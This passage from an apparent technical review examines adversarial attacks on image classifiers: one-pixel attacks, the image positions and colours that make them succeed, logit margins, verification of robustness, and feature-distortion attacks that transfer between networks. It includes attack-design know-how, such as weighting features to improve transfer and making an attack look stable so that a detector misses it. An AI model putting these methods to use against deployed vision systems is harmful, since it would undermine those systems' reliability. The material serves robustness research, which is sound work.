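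Pixels near the border have fewer routes through the network, because some would run off the edge. After seven 3-by-3 convolutions of stride 1, a pixel in the middle of the image has 2,187² routes to the cells of the feature map. A corner pixel has 750², about 12% as many, and a pixel halfway along one side has about 34%. If all the weights were equal, a pixel's total influence would shrink in the same proportion. Pixels at least seven cells from the border lose no routes at this depth, so the border effect explains a lack of successes at the edges better than it explains a peak in the centre.

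One of Alatalo and colleagues' exhaustive tests suggests that a pixel's position relative to the object matters more than its position in the image. For a few handpicked images, they tried 140,608 colours at every pixel, or about 576 million changes per image. This took roughly five hours per image on one graphics processor. In one image, the most effective change lowered the predicted probability of mitosis from 0.987 to 0.269, and every pixel with a meaningful effect lay within the dark spot in the middle. In another image, the dark spot was larger. Pixels at its centre had no effect, although they were in the middle of the image, and pixels along its edge had only a slight effect.

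The second image again shows how probabilities can hide an effect. Its most effective change lowered the probability from 0.99998 to 0.99979, which Alatalo and colleagues describe as practically no change. In log-odds, this is a fall of about 2.4, compared with 5.4 for the image whose classification flipped. So the positions that look weakest on such a map may still have some effect on the margin.

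Shifting the photographs so that the object lies off-centre would test the two explanations directly. If the successful pixels moved with the object, the architecture could explain little of the pattern.

### The colour at that position

A pixel's position and colour together affect an attack's success, and the breast-tissue study gives some evidence on both. Alatalo and colleagues compared the colour of each attack pixel with the average colour of the pixels around it. The attacks that lowered the mitosis score most used pixels whose colours were very different from their surroundings. These pixels were typically yellow, with red and green usually at or close to the maximum of 255 and blue much lower.

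This is indirect evidence that influence helps. At a given pixel, a larger colour difference produces a proportionally larger change in the first layer before the ReLU. Differential evolution also tests moderate colours, so if it repeatedly selects extreme ones, they presumably work better. But some attacks with an even larger colour difference lowered the score by less than 0.2. Alatalo and colleagues take this as a sign that the position mattered too.

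Larger colour changes were not clearly better in attacks that made normal tissue look more like a mitosis. These attacks had smaller colour differences than those in the opposite direction, and their pixels had no typical colour, with standard deviations above 90 in all three channels. Alatalo and colleagues suggest that they work by making an existing dark spot look bigger. A very bright pixel would be a large change, but it would not make the spot look bigger.

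### Regions of success

Two studies map attack success across the whole image. Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring adversarial examples. Patterns of one-pixel attacks*, simplified the task of estimating surgical tools' positions until they could write the correct decision boundary as a formula. They then searched exhaustively for one-pixel attacks at several image sizes and found regions where the attacks often succeeded.

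The images were apparently black and white, judging by a dataset that Morshed and colleagues list, which has image sizes from 16 by 16 to 80 by 80 pixels. Each pixel then has only one other possible value, so an image allows between 256 and 6,400 single-pixel changes, and a computer can try them all quickly. Trying every change avoids a problem with most other evidence, where a search selects which pixels are tested. However, such images are far simpler than photographs, and each pixel carries more of the content.

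Wang and colleagues recorded the pixels and confidences of successful attacks. These pixels always formed regions, which fits the one-in-three rate at adjacent pixels. Attacks were also more likely to succeed in areas of high saliency.

Morshed and colleagues list what seems to be the same work, with 800 CIFAR-10 images and a figure of 79.3% for high-saliency areas. They label this an attack success rate in their table, but it could also be the share of all successes that fell in those areas. In that case, its meaning would depend on how large the areas were. Saliency would be very useful for choosing a pixel if they covered 20% of each image, but useless if they covered 80%, because about 80% of random pixels would also land there.

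### Saliency maps and diverted attention

For a class score $g_c$ and a pixel with colour values $x_r$, $x_g$ and $x_b$, a saliency map usually shows the strongest response to a small change in any one colour:

$$S = \max\left( \left|\frac{\partial g_c}{\partial x_r}\right|, \left|\frac{\partial g_c}{\partial x_g}\right|, \left|\frac{\partial g_c}{\partial x_b}\right| \right)$$

Saliency is computed backwards from the score through the network, so it includes the final layer's class weights. A propagation map follows an actual change to a pixel forwards but stops before those weights, so a pixel can be bright on one map and dim on the other. Saliency is limited because it describes the effect of a small change, while a one-pixel attack makes a large one. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that it still helps identify which positions are vulnerable.

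Vargas and Su thought that the two kinds of map might be closely related, but left the exact relationship as an open question. They proposed the conflicting saliency hypothesis, which holds that an adversarial change disturbs the saliency map enough to change the class. Under this hypothesis, the attack shifts the regions to which the class score is most sensitive away from the object.

When Kotyan and Vargas tested this hypothesis, the saliency maps for the wrong class shifted towards the altered pixels, as the hypothesis predicts. But in maps of the last convolutional layer, attention sometimes moved towards those pixels and sometimes away from them. If a shift in either direction counts as support, almost any result will fit the hypothesis unless it specifies how large a shift is needed to change the predicted class.

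Projected gradient descent, an attack that follows gradients and changes every pixel slightly, also flipped the class. The saliency became more diffuse around the object, but the last convolutional layer's attention for the predicted class stayed in the same region. An attack can therefore flip the class without diverting attention to another part of the image, though one-pixel attacks may still work by diverting it.

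Two features of the method make the maps harder to interpret. First, Kotyan and Vargas computed them from probabilities, and the derivative of a probability depends on its current value. With two classes, it equals $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of the logit difference. If an attack raises the wrong class's probability from 0.1% to 50%, that factor grows 250-fold, so the whole map could become brighter even if each pixel's effect on the logits stayed the same. The location of the bright areas is therefore more informative than their brightness. Second, the method discards negative gradients during backpropagation, so the maps may miss pixels that work by lowering a score.

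The extra examples in Kotyan and Vargas's appendix also come only from successful attacks, so the maps can't show whether diverted attention distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones.

### Positions within a patch

Position matters differently in vision transformers, because their first layer divides the image into separate patches. This layer is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals its filter width, so each pixel falls in exactly one window, without the overlap that Vargas and Su relied on. The layer applies different weights to adjacent pixels in the same patch, and adjacent pixels on opposite sides of a patch border share no window.

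Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, measured how sensitive such models are at each position regardless of what the picture shows. They summed the gradients over 1,000 varied photographs and, separately, over 1,000 images of random noise. In the transformers, the sums formed a regular grid, with higher sensitivity at the centre of each patch than at its edges. Deng and Zhou attribute the repetition to the first layer using the same weights for every patch. The checkerboard in the breast-tissue network may have a similar origin, though it repeats every two pixels instead of every patch.

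The sums describe small changes averaged over many images. A large change to one pixel of a particular photograph could follow a different pattern, and gradients with opposite signs may have cancelled when Deng and Zhou added them. Their maps compare positions within a transformer, so they can't show whether cutting a picture into patches makes one-pixel attacks less likely to succeed than in a convolutional network. None of the studies in Morshed and colleagues' review tested this.

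## How the image affects success

If a perturbation changes the pooled features of two photographs by the same amounts, it also changes their logits by the same amounts, because the final layer is linear. Whether each photograph's label changes then depends on its starting logits. Suppose changing one pixel lowers the "cat" logit by 1, raises the "dog" logit by 1.5 and leaves the "ship" logit unchanged. The table shows the effect on three photographs that a network labels "cat".

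| Photograph | Logits before (cat, dog, ship) | Margin before | Logits after | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 1 | 2 | 5, 5.5, 1 | −0.5 |
| B | 9, 4, 1 | 5 | 8, 5.5, 1 | 2.5 |
| C | 6, 1, 4 | 2 | 5, 2.5, 4 | 1 |

Only photograph A flips. In B, "cat" starts too far ahead. C has the same margin as A, but its nearest rival is "ship", which this pixel doesn't raise. A pixel that raised "ship" instead of "dog" by 1.5 would flip C but not A.

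The image affects both how far changing a pixel moves the logits and how far they have to move for the attack to succeed.

### Noisy photographs and clean ones

The one-pixel attack flipped two to three times as many images from the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 as from the original test set. Su and colleagues counted a Kaggle image as flipped if any of nine targeted searches, one per wrong class, succeeded. They also ran a direct untargeted search on the original images.

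| Network | Kaggle, nine targeted searches | Original, nine targeted searches | Original, one untargeted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 22.67% | 22.60% |
| NiN | 71.66% | 32.00% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 30.33% | 31.40% |

The method of counting makes little difference, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The Kaggle set contains distorted and noisy pictures, made by an unpublished procedure. Su and colleagues kept misclassified images in the Kaggle sample but excluded them from the original one. They also retrained the networks between the two experiments, after removing a pooling layer from NiN and a batch normalisation step from AllConv.

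Misclassified images cannot account for the whole gap. The networks got 13% to 17% of test images wrong. If the Kaggle sample contained the same share and all of them counted as successes, the attack would still have flipped between 56% and 68% of the correctly classified images. The remaining possible explanations are the altered pictures and the retrained networks. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner images, which would mean larger margins. This is plausible, but they report no margins from before the attack, so the comparison doesn't test it.

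The networks' robustness ranking also changed, with VGG16 most robust on the Kaggle images and AllConv on the original ones. Su and colleagues conclude that a network's relative robustness can depend on how confidently it classifies the images, although retraining could also have changed the ranking.

### Which classes an image can reach

With nine targeted searches per image, we can count how many wrong classes one pixel can produce. The average on Kaggle was 1.8 for AllConv, 2.1 for NiN and 1.5 for VGG16. Many images could not be flipped to any other class, and the average among those that could was between 2.3 and 2.9. On the original photographs, the targeted success rates imply between 1.3 and 1.7 classes per vulnerable image. A photograph that one pixel can flip is therefore often close to more than one decision boundary.

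Changing a single pixel could make AllConv classify one picture of a dog as any of the nine other classes, each with a confidence of about 100%. A class with a probability of 99% leads every rival by at least 4.6 in the logits, so single pixels must have moved this image's logits a long way in nine different directions. The image may have started close to the decision boundaries, but that alone can't explain the result. It was also unusually sensitive to single-pixel changes.

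At the other extreme, the one-pixel attack failed to move 31% of the Kaggle images into any other class on AllConv. When the attack could change three pixels, that share fell to 13%, and the success rate for a particular target class rose from 20% to 41%.

The likely wrong class depends on the true one. Cat images flipped to "dog" much more easily than to "automobile", which makes sense if "dog" is usually the nearest other class. The counts were also roughly symmetric, so if many images of one class flipped to another, many usually flipped the other way. This would happen if both classes had many images close to the boundary they share.

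One exception was that on the original images, ships often flipped to "airplane" but airplanes seldom flipped to "ship". Su and colleagues suggest that a class with a wide region can have many images far from the boundary, while a class with a long, thin region has most of its images near it. The asymmetries differed between networks, and samples of 300 to 500 images contain only about 30 to 50 of each class, so some of the exceptions may be due to chance.

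### Trying every pixel

Differential evolution may fail to find a one-pixel change that alters an image's classification even when one exists. For small greyscale images, a computer can check by trying every one-pixel change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 255 other possible values, which makes about 200,000 changes in total.

In 2023, researchers ran this exhaustive search on 10,000 MNIST test images with three convolutional networks. The most accurate network they describe had ten convolutional layers and misclassified only 0.22% of the images, but changing a single pixel could flip its prediction on 2.16% of them. For all three networks, the share of images that could be flipped this way was 3 to 10 times the ordinary error rate. For the remaining images, almost 98% in the ten-layer network's case, setting any one pixel to any whole-number brightness does not flip the prediction.

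This search found every successful change, so it also shows how successes cluster within an image. Most vulnerable pixels had vulnerable neighbours. Testing only every second pixel in each direction, a quarter of the total, would have found 94.53% of the attacks. Successful brightness values also formed long runs, and testing only every fifth value would have found 99.02% of the attacks. The researchers suggest that an attack works as soon as the brightness passes some threshold, which we would expect if the margin falls steadily as the pixel changes. The two outermost rings of pixels make up 27% of the image but contained only 3.9% of the attacks. MNIST digits sit near the middle of the image, as do the subjects of CIFAR-10 photographs.

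An exhaustive search is much harder in colour, because a CIFAR-10 photograph allows roughly 86,000 times as many changes as an MNIST image.

### Proving that no pixel works

Formal verification can rule out a flip without trying each permitted change. It calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over each rival class. If every bound is above zero, no permitted change can flip the prediction.

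To calculate it, a verifier encloses each ReLU between straight lines and works backwards through the network until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true lead. Let $\ell$ be the value of this function on the original image, and let $d_v$ be the most that changing pixel $v$ can lower it. If at most $t$ pixels may change, then

$$\text{lead} \ge \ell - (\text{sum of the } t \text{ largest } d_v)$$

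Suppose a function valid for up to four changed pixels gives $\ell = 4$, and the largest values of $d_v$ are 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The lead stays at 2.7 or more with one changed pixel and at 0.7 or more with three, so neither can cause a flip. With four, the lower bound is −0.1, but the true lead may be well above it, so the bound doesn't prove that a flip exists. The verifier then has to divide the problem into smaller cases with tighter bounds.

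*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) splits the verification problem into groups of pixels. If no change to a group of 34 pixels can change an image's classification, no change to any four of them can either, so one proof covers many sets of four. The groups together must contain every possible set of four. In a smaller example with seven pixels, seven well-chosen groups of three contain all 21 pairs. When the verifier's bound cannot prove robustness for a group, the verifier splits it into smaller groups, and an exact solver handles any that remain undecided at the smallest size.

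An MNIST image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels. For one such image and a fully connected network, the verifier of Shapira and colleagues started with 292,561 groups averaging 34 pixels. It made 659,326 bound calculations, including those for smaller groups, and took 23.49 minutes on eight graphics processors. On average, it proved resistance to five changed pixels 5.1 times as fast as Calzone, the same research group's earlier verifier from 2023, which often failed to finish such a proof within five hours.

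Checking single pixels is far easier, because an MNIST image has only 784 of them. In that example, calculating a bound for a group of 34 pixels took about 16 milliseconds. At the same speed, checking each pixel once would take about 13 seconds.

In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) first ran an attack to exclude images that could be misclassified after changing a few pixels, then tried to prove that the rest were safe. On nine MNIST networks with 100 test images each, they proved that between 89% and 94% of the correctly classified images withstand any change to up to three pixels, which includes any one-pixel change. The share was about 79% on two networks for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of greyscale clothing pictures. On all eleven networks, every correctly classified image had either a known attack or a proof for the three-pixel limit. The average proof took less than 17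 seconds on a server with four graphics processors.

The results for CIFAR-10 are much more limited. Deng and colleagues tested ten photographs on one network, which classified nine correctly. Four of the nine had known attacks that changed up to three pixels. The verifier proved four of the other five safe, taking about five minutes each on average. That network has 4,852 neurons, while the smallest standard CIFAR-10 ResNet computes about 188,000 convolutional activations per image. Verification is slow even for small networks when more pixels can change. At six pixels on one Fashion-MNIST network, Deng and colleagues proved only 4 of 47 candidate images safe within their half-hour limit.

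### How well the margin predicts vulnerability

Since proofs take a lot of computation, it would help if the logit margin, which takes one run of the network to compute, showed which images are easy to flip. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) for attacks that may change every pixel slightly. They define an image's input margin as the size of the smallest change that flips its class, measured by the largest change to any one colour value. A network is "margin-consistent" if images with larger logit margins always have larger input margins.

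They prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable images by their logit margin. If the input margin and the logit margin rank all images in the same order, then for any attack budget, one cut-off on the logit margin separates the images that can be flipped from those that can't. If the margins rank two images in opposite orders, a budget between the two input margins makes one image vulnerable and leaves the other safe, but the safe one has the smaller logit margin, so no cut-off can classify both correctly.

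Ngnawé and colleagues measured how closely 32 networks came to this ideal, all trained to resist attacks. Of these, 19 were trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They got the input margin of each of the 10,000 test images from an attack that looks for the nearest boundary. Kendall's rank correlation between the two margins ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and was at least 0.68 for all but two networks. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.68 means that the two margins put 84% of image pairs in the same order.

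Next, they used the logit margin to identify images whose predicted class could be changed by moving each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They scored the margin by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| Networks | Rank correlation | AUROC | Safe images flagged when catching 95% of vulnerable ones |
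|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with high margin consistency | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 12% to 33% |
| XU80 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| DI0 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |

Low robustness alone does not explain the two exceptions, since XU80 kept the right class under attack on 64% of images, one of the highest rates in the comparison. For both exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the input margin from the features just before the final layer. This raised the AUROC to 0.94 for XU80 and 0.88 for DI0, so the features contained information about vulnerability that the logit margin did not capture.

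One proposed explanation for margin consistency is that the layers before the logits roughly preserve distances, at least in the directions that lead to a boundary. A limit on how much the network can stretch a change isn't enough, because it may stretch changes to one image close to that limit and changes to another far less. The image with the larger logit margin could then still be the easier one to flip.

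These results may not apply to one-pixel attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues studied only networks trained for robustness, because small changes to every pixel can make an ordinary network misclassify nearly all images, which leaves little to predict. One-pixel attacks succeed on only some images even against ordinary networks, and whether the results hold in that case is an open question.

How easily an image can be flipped also depends on whether the attack changes every pixel or only one. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the absolute derivatives of the margin with respect to pixel $i$'s three colour values, each scaled from 0 to 1. In the linear approximation, changing every value by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by as much as $\varepsilon \sum_i s_i$, whereas changing only pixel $i$ can lower it by at most $s_i$. Suppose two photographs of 1,024 pixels each have a margin of 2 and $s_i$ that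 add up to 100. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, an attack on all pixels can lower either margin by about 3.1, enough for a flip. If the first photograph's sensitivity is spread evenly over its pixels, changing one pixel can lower its margin by only about 0.1. If one pixel in the second has an $s_i$ of 3, changing that pixel alone could flip it.

### Does testing an image's stability add anything?

Another way to judge a prediction is to distort the image slightly and see whether the class changes. Kalita and Singh compared this method with using the network's confidence. They applied six mild distortions, such as blurring and JPEG compression, to each image. Their consistency score gives equal weight to how often the class stayed the same and how little the confidence changed. The comparison covered 201 evaluations of convolutional networks, transformers and small ensembles, most with 1,000 images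 each. They measured how well each score separates correct predictions from errors, not which images an attacker can flip.

On undistorted data, confidence outperformed the consistency score in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, confidence had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for the consistency score. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, how often the class stayed the same under the distortions had an AUROC of 0.508, barely above chance, while the margin had an AUROC of 0.773.

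Kalita and Singh explain this with their inequality, under which a prediction flips only if the logits move far enough relative to the margin. In the convolutional networks, the length of the logit change was almost unrelated to the margin, so the images that flipped were mostly those with small margins. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins, the length of the logit change separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. This result is weak evidence about one-pixel attacks, because they did not test whether a longer change made a flip more likely at a given margin.

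The same inequality lets them give a guarantee from the margin alone. They measured how far the distortions moved the logits of 1,000 other images and multiplied each image's largest movement by $\sqrt{2}$. They then certified a new image as stable if its margin exceeded about 95% of those values. The chance that an image is certified and still flips is then at most 5%, and in the worst of 84 runs it was 0.3%. The share of images that qualified was only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs.

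This guarantee covers distortions drawn in the same way as those used to set the threshold. Setting the threshold with random one-pixel changes would protect only against random changes, whereas an attacker looks for the rare pixel that moves the logits much further in the direction the attack needs.

### When the margin misleads

A wrong prediction can have a large margin, which may make it hard to flip. Kalita and Singh showed this by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with only 2% of the usual bird and cat photographs. The classifiers recognised just 9% of birds and cats, yet 82% of the mild distortions left their predictions for these images unchanged. Training had biased the classifiers toward the common classes, and they consistently assigned the rare animals to those classes.

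Noise causes a related problem, overconfidence. On four kinds of noisy CIFAR-10 images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. The consistency score detected errors better than the margin did, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher. Blurring was the most useful test because it removes some of the noise, and a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise. Kalita and Singh also combined consistency with confidence, but they needed labelled examples of similar noise to benefit. When they trained on other kinds of distortion instead, the gain almost disappeared.

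Confidence is most misleading after an attack has succeeded. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, which can keep changing an image after it crosses the decision boundary. When each colour value could move by up to 8 steps out of 255, confidence separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.023. This means that, given one clean and one attacked image, a network was almost always more confident about the attacked one. Confidence should be less misleading after one-pixel attacks that stop as soon as the predicted class changes, since they tend to leave the wrong class only slightly ahead.

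The consistency score separated the same clean and attacked images with an AUROC of 0.73, and 0.83 for a weaker attack limited to 2 steps. The distance that the features before the final layer moved under the mild distortions separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 across the three attack strengths. This distance measures how unstable an image's features are after the attack, not the influence of the attack itself.

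An attacker who knows about such a check can try to evade it. When Kalita and Singh made the attack also favour stability under the distortions, the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.09 with a limit of 4 steps, so attacked images looked more stable than clean ones. But only 6% of these attacks changed the class, compared with 98% of attacks that ignored the check. They did not test the distance between features in this way, so its high scores apply only to attackers who don't try to evade it.

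## Whether the size of internal change predicts success in other attacks and models

Researchers have also measured internal change for many other perturbations, most of which change every pixel a little instead of one pixel a lot. Several of the results support the general claim that a larger internal change makes a flip more likely.

### Attacked images and noisy images

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, compared how far attacks and random noise move the activations of Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each layer $l$ they computed

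$$E_l = \frac{\| f_l(x_p) - f_l(x) \|_1}{\| f_l(x) \|_1}$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations for the original image, $f_l(x_p)$ the list for the perturbed one, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ the sum of absolute values. A level of 0.1 means that the total change is a tenth of the layer's total original activation. Dividing by the layer's own activity makes layers easier to compare than PMavg, the average absolute difference, does.

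They averaged these levels over 30 attacked images. The attack followed gradients on three networks at once, including Inception-v3, and could change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255. By the top layer, the attack had changed the activations much more than Gaussian noise had. The main text doesn't give the strength of the noise, so part of the gap could come from a difference in how much the input was changed.

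A second result in the same paper doesn't depend on that. Liao and colleagues trained networks called denoisers to clean attacked images before Inception-v3 classified them. Some learned to restore the original pixels, and others the original internal activations or logits. The table gives results for attacks of up to 16 steps, along with the pixel change left after denoising, in the paper's units. Without an attack, Inception-v3 classified 76.7% of the images correctly.

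| Treatment of the attacked image | Remaining pixel change | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder trained on pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net trained on pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| U-net trained on logits | Larger than with no treatment | 69.2% |

The pixel-trained U-net removed about 62% of the pixel change, yet accuracy fell slightly. The remaining change grew from layer to layer, and at the top layer it was close to the change from an untreated attack. The logit-trained U-net left the pixels further from the original than the attack had, but the change at the top layer was close to that caused by random noise. For these two U-nets, the error rate corresponds to the change at the top layer, not to the change in the pixels.

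Liao and colleagues came very close to testing influence with another version, which they trained only to reduce the total absolute difference in the last feature maps, without class labels. Accuracy rose to 67.4%, so reducing the influence prevented most of the errors. We would expect this, since a flip requires some minimum change in those maps. The result doesn't show whether, among perturbations that all exceed that minimum, those that cause larger changes flip more images.

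These attacks did not account for the denoiser. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) presents adversarial images made against it, with changes of at most 4 steps. These images undermine the defence but don't affect the layer measurements.

Researchers still use the relative size of the internal change as a guide to where a network is weak. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* averages a similar ratio over a batch of inputs as a practical proxy for how much each layer amplifies a perturbation.

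### Attacks that aim only for internal change

If larger internal changes are more dangerous, an attacker should be able to cause errors by maximising the change and ignoring the class. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) built such an attack in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*. It first adds random noise to an image. It then measures the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed activations in one middle layer of VGG-16, changes the pixels in the direction that increases this distance, and limits each colour value to within 16 of the original. It repeats this process up to 100 times and uses neither labels nor class scores.

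The resulting images fooled networks that were not used to make them. Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 5.1%, and ResNet-152's from 96.1% to 15.6%. This is good evidence that the size of the internal change matters. The largest changes that a small perturbation can produce evidently tend to disturb features that networks use to classify.

Knowing the class can help, though. On a CIFAR-10 network that Naseer and colleagues attacked directly, pure distortion reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 11.9%, while an iterative attack on the training loss reduced it to 2.5%. On MNIST, distortion was more effective. It reduced accuracy to 4.4%, while the loss attack and a second one that adds momentum both reduced it to exactly 40.66%. Perhaps both loss attacks got stuck on the same images because the gradient of the loss had nearly vanished there. If so, the MNIST result reflects a weakness of those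 attacks more than the value of distortion.

Naseer and colleagues also write that the iterative loss attack can reduce a network's accuracy to 0% while producing little internal distortion. However, they measure distortion in the features of VGG-16, while the attack fooled Inception-v3, whose own activations may have changed a lot. The result is therefore not clear evidence that predictions can flip when influence inside the network is weak.

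In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) measured the change inside the attacked network. They compared their Feature Disruptive Attack with three versions of projected gradient descent that optimise different quantities. The distances below are cosine distances between the original and attacked features just before the final layer, so 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

| Attack | ResNet-152: distance | ResNet-152: flips | Inception-v3: distance | Inception-v3: flips |
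|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the margin | 0.37 | 99.6% | 0.41 | 99.1% |
| Increase the loss for the predicted class | 0.49 | 99.5% | 0.51 | 99.2% |
| Move towards the least likely class | 0.60 | 88.2% | 0.49 | 89.1% |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 0.81 | 97.7% | 0.55 | 99.8% |

On ResNet-152, the attack on the margin changed the features least and flipped the most images. The attack aimed at the least likely class changed them more and flipped the fewest, presumably because that class is farther away than the nearest boundary. On Inception-v3, the attack that changed the features most also flipped the most images, but three of the four flip rates are within a percentage point of one another.

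The comparison is rough because Ganeshan and colleagues measured the distances with a limit of 8 steps and the flips with a limit of 4, and because cosine distance ignores changes in the features' overall length. Their attack also tests more than size. At each position, it lowers activations above the average over the filters and raises those below it, on the assumption that high activations support the predicted class.

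Attacks that caused larger internal changes also did more harm when the network's features were used for captioning. Ganeshan and colleagues made attacked images with Inception-v3 and gave them to a captioning program built on the same network. The program's score for agreement with human captions fell from 103 to 48 under projected gradient descent, and to 4.9 under the Feature Disruptive Attack. White noise scored 2.8. Two attacks that both change the network's label for nearly every image can therefore leave very different amounts of usable information in the features.

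### Weighting the change by its effect on the class

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that distorting all features alike wastes effort on those that matter little or that only one network uses. Their attack gives every activation a weight $\Delta$, based on how strongly the true class's logit responds to that activation. It then changes the image to make the weighted sum

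$$\sum \Delta \odot f_k(x^{adv})$$

as small as possible, where $f_k$ are the activations of a chosen layer and $\odot$ multiplies them one by one with their weights. This lowers activations that support the true class and raises those that count against it. The weights play the same part as the class weights of the final layer, but in the middle of the network and for the true class alone, without choosing a rival.

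A gradient computed from one image is noisy, so Wang, Guo and colleagues make 30 copies of the image, blank out about 30% of the pixels at random in each, and average the gradients. Averaging tends to cancel responses to incidental details and preserve those that depend on the object.

They compared this attack with Naseer and colleagues' unweighted distortion, using the same layers and limit of 16 steps. The first two columns give the success rate on the network used to make the images. The other two are averages calculated from the reported rates on six other networks.

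| Network used to make the images | Same network: unweighted | Same network: weighted | Six others: unweighted | Six others: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 90.2% | 98.3% | 43.9% | 74.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 77.0% | 89.2% | 57.0% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 70.2% | 87.3% |
| VGG-16 | 93.2% | 99.8% | 74.2% | 96.0% |

Weighting helps in every case. It cuts failures on the network used to make the images by at least half, and on VGG-16 from 6.8% to 0.2%.

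A further experiment compared three objectives for the same attack. The first was the unweighted sum of absolute differences in a layer, $\sum |f_k(x) - f_k(x^{adv})|$. Apart from a constant factor, this is Vargas and Su's PMavg summed over all positions, so this version maximises influence itself. The second used weights from the unaltered image, and the third used the averaged weights. The third had the highest success rate by a large margin in every comparison.

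However, the gap between the two attacks is smaller when the unweighted one runs for longer. Wang, Guo and colleagues report using ten steps in all their experiments, whereas Naseer and colleagues allowed up to 100. Both groups made images using the same layer of VGG-16 and tested them on Inception networks.

| Network tested | Unweighted, 10 steps | Unweighted, up to 100 steps | Weighted, 10 steps |
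|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 73.6% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Inception-v4 | 72.8% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 57.1% | 86.4% | 92.3% |

The middle column is 100% minus the accuracy that Naseer and colleagues report, so it includes images that the network got wrong before the attack (0 to 5%, depending on the network). The two studies also used different step sizes. Even so, much of the apparent advantage of weighting could be speed, since a long search for a large internal change succeeds nearly as often as a short search for a large weighted change.

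Wang, Guo and colleagues don't report how far each attack moved the features, so their results don't show that the successful images had smaller internal changes. The results do show that class gradients guide an attacker better than size alone. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) also weights middle-layer features by importance, and makes the same criticism of attacks that distort features indiscriminately.

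### Large changes to the picture that keep the class

In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for large changes to an image that keep its class, whereas most attacks look for small changes that flip it. They repeatedly change an image in the direction that lowers the loss for its true class, until people can no longer recognise it. With a nominal size of 80 steps, their best method on Inception-v3 kept the class on 91.7% of the images, and the network's average confidence was 94.4%. The reported similarity scores imply a typical change of about 110 to 128 steps per colour value across the four methods and four networks.

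Only the network used to make an image could still classify it. The other networks assigned images their original class less than 4% of the time, so the method preserved little beyond what that one network responds to.

The large change here is in the pixels, so this isn't strong evidence that a large internal change can leave the class alone. Nie and colleagues didn't measure distances between activations in any layer. They looked inside the network only through a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-level features in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to lie close together. In the plot, the altered images overlap with the originals more than images from an ordinary attack do. Distances on such a plot are unreliable, but the overlap suggests that the high-level features stayed fairly similar. If so, these images would be examples of weak influence and no flip. It's also possible that the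 features moved a long way in a direction that favours the original class.

### Robot actions and text

World action models combine a representation of how a scene changes with a part that chooses a robot's actions. In *PASA-KV*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked one such model, FastWAM, and asked whether the layers whose activations changed most were also the layers where an attack caused the most task failures. The result therefore concerns a robot's actions rather than classification.

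The action part receives information from the visual part through attention. Each region of the picture has a key and a value, and the match between the key and an action query sets how much of the region's value the action part receives. For each of 30 layers, Wu and colleagues measured how far an attack moved the keys and values, relative to their original size. The size of the change correlated with the attack's strength at 0.316 for keys and 0.528 for values.

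With only 30 layers, a correlation of 0.316 could easily be due to chance (a standard test gives a probability of about 9%), while 0.528 very likely isn't. If both quantities followed bell curves, ranking two randomly chosen layers by displacement would give the right order about 60% of the time for keys and 68% for values. Displacement is therefore somewhat predictive, but unreliable for any particular layer. When Wu and colleagues attacked layers chosen by displacement, the robot still succeeded in 47.5% of trials. With evenly spaced or randomly chosen layers, its success rate ranged from 18.5% to 86.5%.

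Their explanation resembles the projection argument for classifiers. For small changes $\delta k_j$ in the keys and $\delta v_j$ in the values, what action query $q_i$ receives changes by about

$$\delta y_i \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_j a_{ij}\,(q_i^\top \delta k_j)(v_j - y_i) + \sum_j a_{ij}\,\delta v_j$$

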